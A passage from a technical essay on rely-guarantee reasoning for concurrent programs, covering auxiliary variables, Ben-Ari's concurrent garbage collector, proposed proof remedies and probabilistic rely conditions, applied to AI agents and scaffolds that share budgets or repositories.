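All four assertions are stable, and the two on the right together give x = 2. Neither rely condition limits how often the other agent adds. That limit comes from the other agent's own postcondition, and the equation applies it to *x*.

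Auxiliary code may read the program's real variables but not write to them. Vafeiadis and colleagues also require it to terminate. Deleting it then leaves the program's behaviour unchanged, so whatever the proof shows about *x* holds for the original program. Because the auxiliary statements never run, the proof can treat each as part of the real atomic step next to it.

The same device proves a rule from the section on model calls, that a scaffold can safely test a ≤ r − 50 if others spend at most 50 in total. Let *s* be the total that the second agent has spent, and suppose that its tool layer keeps *s* at 50 or below. Each of its payments lowers *b* and raises *s* by the same amount, so b + s does not change. The first scaffold's proof then runs as follows:

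- After the read, r = b and s ≥ 0, so b + s ≥ r. This assertion is stable, even if others also add refunds.
- When the model answers, b ≥ r − s, and since s ≤ 50, b ≥ r − 50.
- If 0 ≤ a ≤ r − 50, then a ≤ b, and the subtraction is safe.

The test is sometimes too strict. If the second agent has already spent its 50 before the read, the first scaffold reads 50 and is not allowed to spend anything, although nobody else can spend any more. The scaffold cannot look up *s*, because *s* exists only in the proof. If the tool layer stored that total in the database, the scaffold could read it together with the balance and set aside only what the second agent can still spend.

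Auxiliary variables have a drawback that Jones has criticized for years. As Wickerson explains, the need for one may arise only when someone combines threads that are already verified. Those threads then need extra statements and new proofs, so they depend on other programs' code, which rely-guarantee reasoning was meant to avoid. In his slides *Exploring limits of Rely-Guarantee approach* (Jones, 2018), Jones points out that in the extreme such variables can specify the environment's entire code, for instance by tracking which line it has reached.

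### A collector that needs steps in the right order

A rely condition can also fail because it has to require steps to happen in a certain order. The standard example is Mordechai Ben-Ari's garbage collector, which frees a program's unused memory while the program, called the *mutator*, keeps running. Memory consists of nodes that point to one another, and the mutator can use every node it can reach from a fixed set of roots. The collector goes through the nodes and, for each marked node, marks the nodes it points to. It repeats this until a pass leaves the number of marked nodes unchanged, then frees every unmarked node.

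*The Complexity of Interference* (Yatapanage, 2026) shows how an unlucky sequence of steps frees a node that is still in use. In this sequence, A and B are marked and C is not.

| Step | Nodes that point to C |
|---|---|
| The collector examines A, which points to nothing | B |
| The mutator redirects a pointer in A to C | A and B |
| The mutator removes the pointer from B | A |
| The collector examines B, which now points to nothing | A |
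| The pass ends with no new marks, and the collector frees C | A |

Ben-Ari's algorithm prevents this by requiring the mutator, after it redirects a pointer, to mark the new target before it changes another pointer. In the example, the mutator would mark C before touching B. The number of marked nodes would rise, so the collector would make another pass.

The collector needs to rely on this order, but no relation on the shared state can express it. For example, a state in which A and B both point to the unmarked C can arise in two ways. If both pointers are old and the collector has yet to examine A, the mutator may remove the pointer from B. If the mutator has just redirected A and still has to mark C, it must not remove that pointer. The shared state before and after the removal is the same in both cases, so a rely condition must either allow the removal in both or forbid it in both. Allowing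 it makes the condition too weak to protect C, and forbidding it makes the condition false of a mutator that follows the rules.

Jones calls the correctness argument a "three state argument" because it involves the states before the redirection, after it and after the mark. In *Investigating the limits of rely/guarantee relations based on a concurrent garbage collector example*, Jones and Yatapanage (2019) conclude that this step of the development appears to lie just beyond what rely/guarantee relations can express.

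These papers concern memory, but agents can produce the same pattern. An agent that deletes unused files from a repository acts as a garbage collector, imports act as pointers, and a coding agent that moves imports acts as the mutator.

### Four remedies

The first remedy is an auxiliary variable, *tbm* ("to be marked"). The mutator sets it to C in the same atomic step as the redirection and clears it in the same step that marks C. The two histories now lead to different states, and the rely condition can require the mutator to mark C and clear *tbm* before doing anything else. Yatapanage objects that the collector's specification then contains details of the mutator's unfinished work.

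*Possible values* is a notation that Jones developed with colleagues for the set of all values that a variable holds during an operation. If a program reads a variable while others are changing it, it may get neither the first value nor the last, but it does get one of the possible values. Jones uses the notation for the phase of the collector that clears the marks. This phase cannot ensure that a node is unmarked when the phase ends, since the mutator may have marked it again, but it can ensure that the node was unmarked at some moment. However, a set does not record the order of the values. Jones and Yatapanage used possible values in their 2019 development and still found no suitable conditions that kept the two components' proofs separate.

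Temporal logic can state the order directly. In the logic of Nemati and Dam, which refers to the past, one could write something like

```
Always ( Remove  →  (¬Redirect  Since  (Mark ∨ Start)) )
```

The formula is not in their paper. It means that whenever the mutator removes a pointer, it has not redirected one since it last marked a node, or since the start. Yatapanage considers a forward-looking version but objects that the proof would have to cover entire runs, whereas rely-guarantee reasoning is attractive because it covers single steps. Jones worries that such an expressive notation leads back to reasoning about the combined code.

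Yatapanage's own proposal is a rule called *holds for all*. It addresses a rely condition that mentions one component's private variable, which the other component's guarantee cannot mention. The other component instead proves its property for every possible value, and the first then substitutes its own. In the budget example, the scaffold needs r ≤ b to survive the refund script's steps, but the script's developer has never heard of *r*. The developer can prove

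```
for every number w:    w ≤ b   implies   w ≤ b′
```

because the script only adds money. Putting *r* for *w* gives what the scaffold needs. (Here the general claim is just another way of writing b ≤ b′, so the rule gains nothing over Up.)

For the collector, *w* ranges over sets of nodes. The collector keeps a private set of nodes that it has examined and might not revisit, and at first no marked node in this set points to an unmarked one. The mutator's part of the proof shows that if any set has this property, one of two things is true after the mutator's steps. Either every unmarked node that a marked node in the set points to is also reachable by a route the collector has yet to explore, or the number of marked nodes has risen, which causes another pass. The collector's part allows both outcomes, and its rely condition no longer mentions *tbm*, which remains in the mutator's part.

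The rule is sound by simple substitution. Finding the property is difficult, but Yatapanage regards this as a benefit because the property explains why the marking is needed. Her proof for the collector is on paper, and its mechanical check is unfinished. The check matters more than usual here because several published proofs of this algorithm, including Ben-Ari's own, contained errors.

### Writers nobody can instrument

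All four remedies change the proof, but some also need a proof about the other writer. Those are of limited use when that writer is a person or a closed tool.

| Remedy | What it needs from the other writer | If the writer is a person or a closed tool |
|---|---|---|
| Auxiliary variable | a proof of how its steps change the variable | any limit on the variable is an assumption |
| Possible values | nothing | works, for facts about the past |
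| Temporal logic | a proof that its steps come in the right order | the order is an assumption |
| Holds for all | a guarantee that covers every value of *w* | there is no guarantee to start from |

The first row may seem surprising, because an auxiliary variable needs no code at run time. Defining *s* as the total the accountant has withdrawn requires installing nothing on her computer, but we have no reason to believe that s ≤ 50. For the second agent, the code of its tool layer provided that reason.

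The remedies that work for such writers change the system. One is to store the auxiliary variable as real data. Many databases support triggers, small programs that run as part of every change to a table. A trigger could add each withdrawal to a stored total and refuse any that would take the total above 50. This would apply to both the accountant's console and a closed tool, provided neither has permission to switch the trigger off. The updates to the total would also have to be safe against concurrent withdrawals, or two people could each withdraw the last of the limit.

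Another option is to remove the intermediate state. Jones's slides include a simplified collector in which the mutator redirects a pointer and marks its new target in one atomic step. An ordinary relation is then enough, because it can state that the new target of every changed pointer is marked afterwards. Ben-Ari's mutator cannot combine the two steps, but a repository tool might. If the only way to move an import also registers the imported file as in use in the same transaction, no person or agent can do one without the other.

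If people edit the files directly, the cleanup agent has to check that nothing imports a file and delete that file in a single atomic step. Ordinary file systems can't do this across a whole repository, so the agent may have to move files to an archive and leave the deletion to somebody else.

### Would a probabilistic rely condition help?

One might object that *Any* is too pessimistic. The accountant could empty the account during a model call, but she almost never does, and a proof that a payment is safe 99.9% of the time would be useful.

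*Probabilistic Rely-guarantee Calculus* (McIver, Rabehaja and Struth, 2014) extends rely-guarantee reasoning to programs that make random choices, and derives lower bounds on the probability that a concurrent program is correct. Its worked example is a parallel sieve for prime numbers with some probability of failure.

The theory does not supply the probabilities, though. When McIver and colleagues leave a choice between two actions open, they allow every possible mixture of the two. The description "sometimes refunds and sometimes withdraws" therefore includes a writer who always withdraws, and a lower bound has to hold for that writer too. Under *Any*, the guaranteed probability that the account still holds 70 after the model call is 0. Their model also lets the timing of steps depend on the current state, so a bound must hold even if withdrawals tend to happen when they do the most damage.

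A numerical rely condition would have to limit both the probability that a step breaks R and the number of steps other writers take. Suppose that, whatever has happened so far, each step by another writer breaks R with probability at most ε, and that others take at most n steps during the run. Then all these steps obey R with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ, and in those runs the ordinary judgement applies. With ε = 0.001, the bound is about 90% for 100 steps and less than 1% for 5,000. Unlike an ordinary rely condition, this one needs a limit on n, because for any fixed ε above 0 the bound falls toward 0 as n grows.

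Estimating ε takes a lot of data. If 3,000 independent model calls pass without a forbidden change, one can be about 95% confident that the rate is below one in 1,000 calls. At a rate of one in 1,000, a system that makes 1,000 calls a day still has a 63% chance of at least one forbidden change each day. Showing that the rate is below one in a million would take about three million clean calls. The log would also have to record every writer's changes, with timestamps precise enough to show whether each change happened during a call. It would need the sizes of the withdrawals too, since a small one may do no harm.

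Showing that other writers act independently of the agent is harder than collecting enough log data. An agent and an accountant may both react to the same invoice, so her withdrawals would cluster around the agent's payments. Her habits may also change once she sees agents spending from the account, which logs from before the agents arrived would not show. An attacker who can write to the data will choose the worst moment, so past frequencies provide no bound on the chance of a conflict.

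The bound can therefore be false, just as Up was, and the proof would again not reveal the error. Interference rates are safer to use in a scaffold that already has a validated write. There they predict how often the write will fail, and a bad estimate leads to some extra model calls instead of an overdraft.
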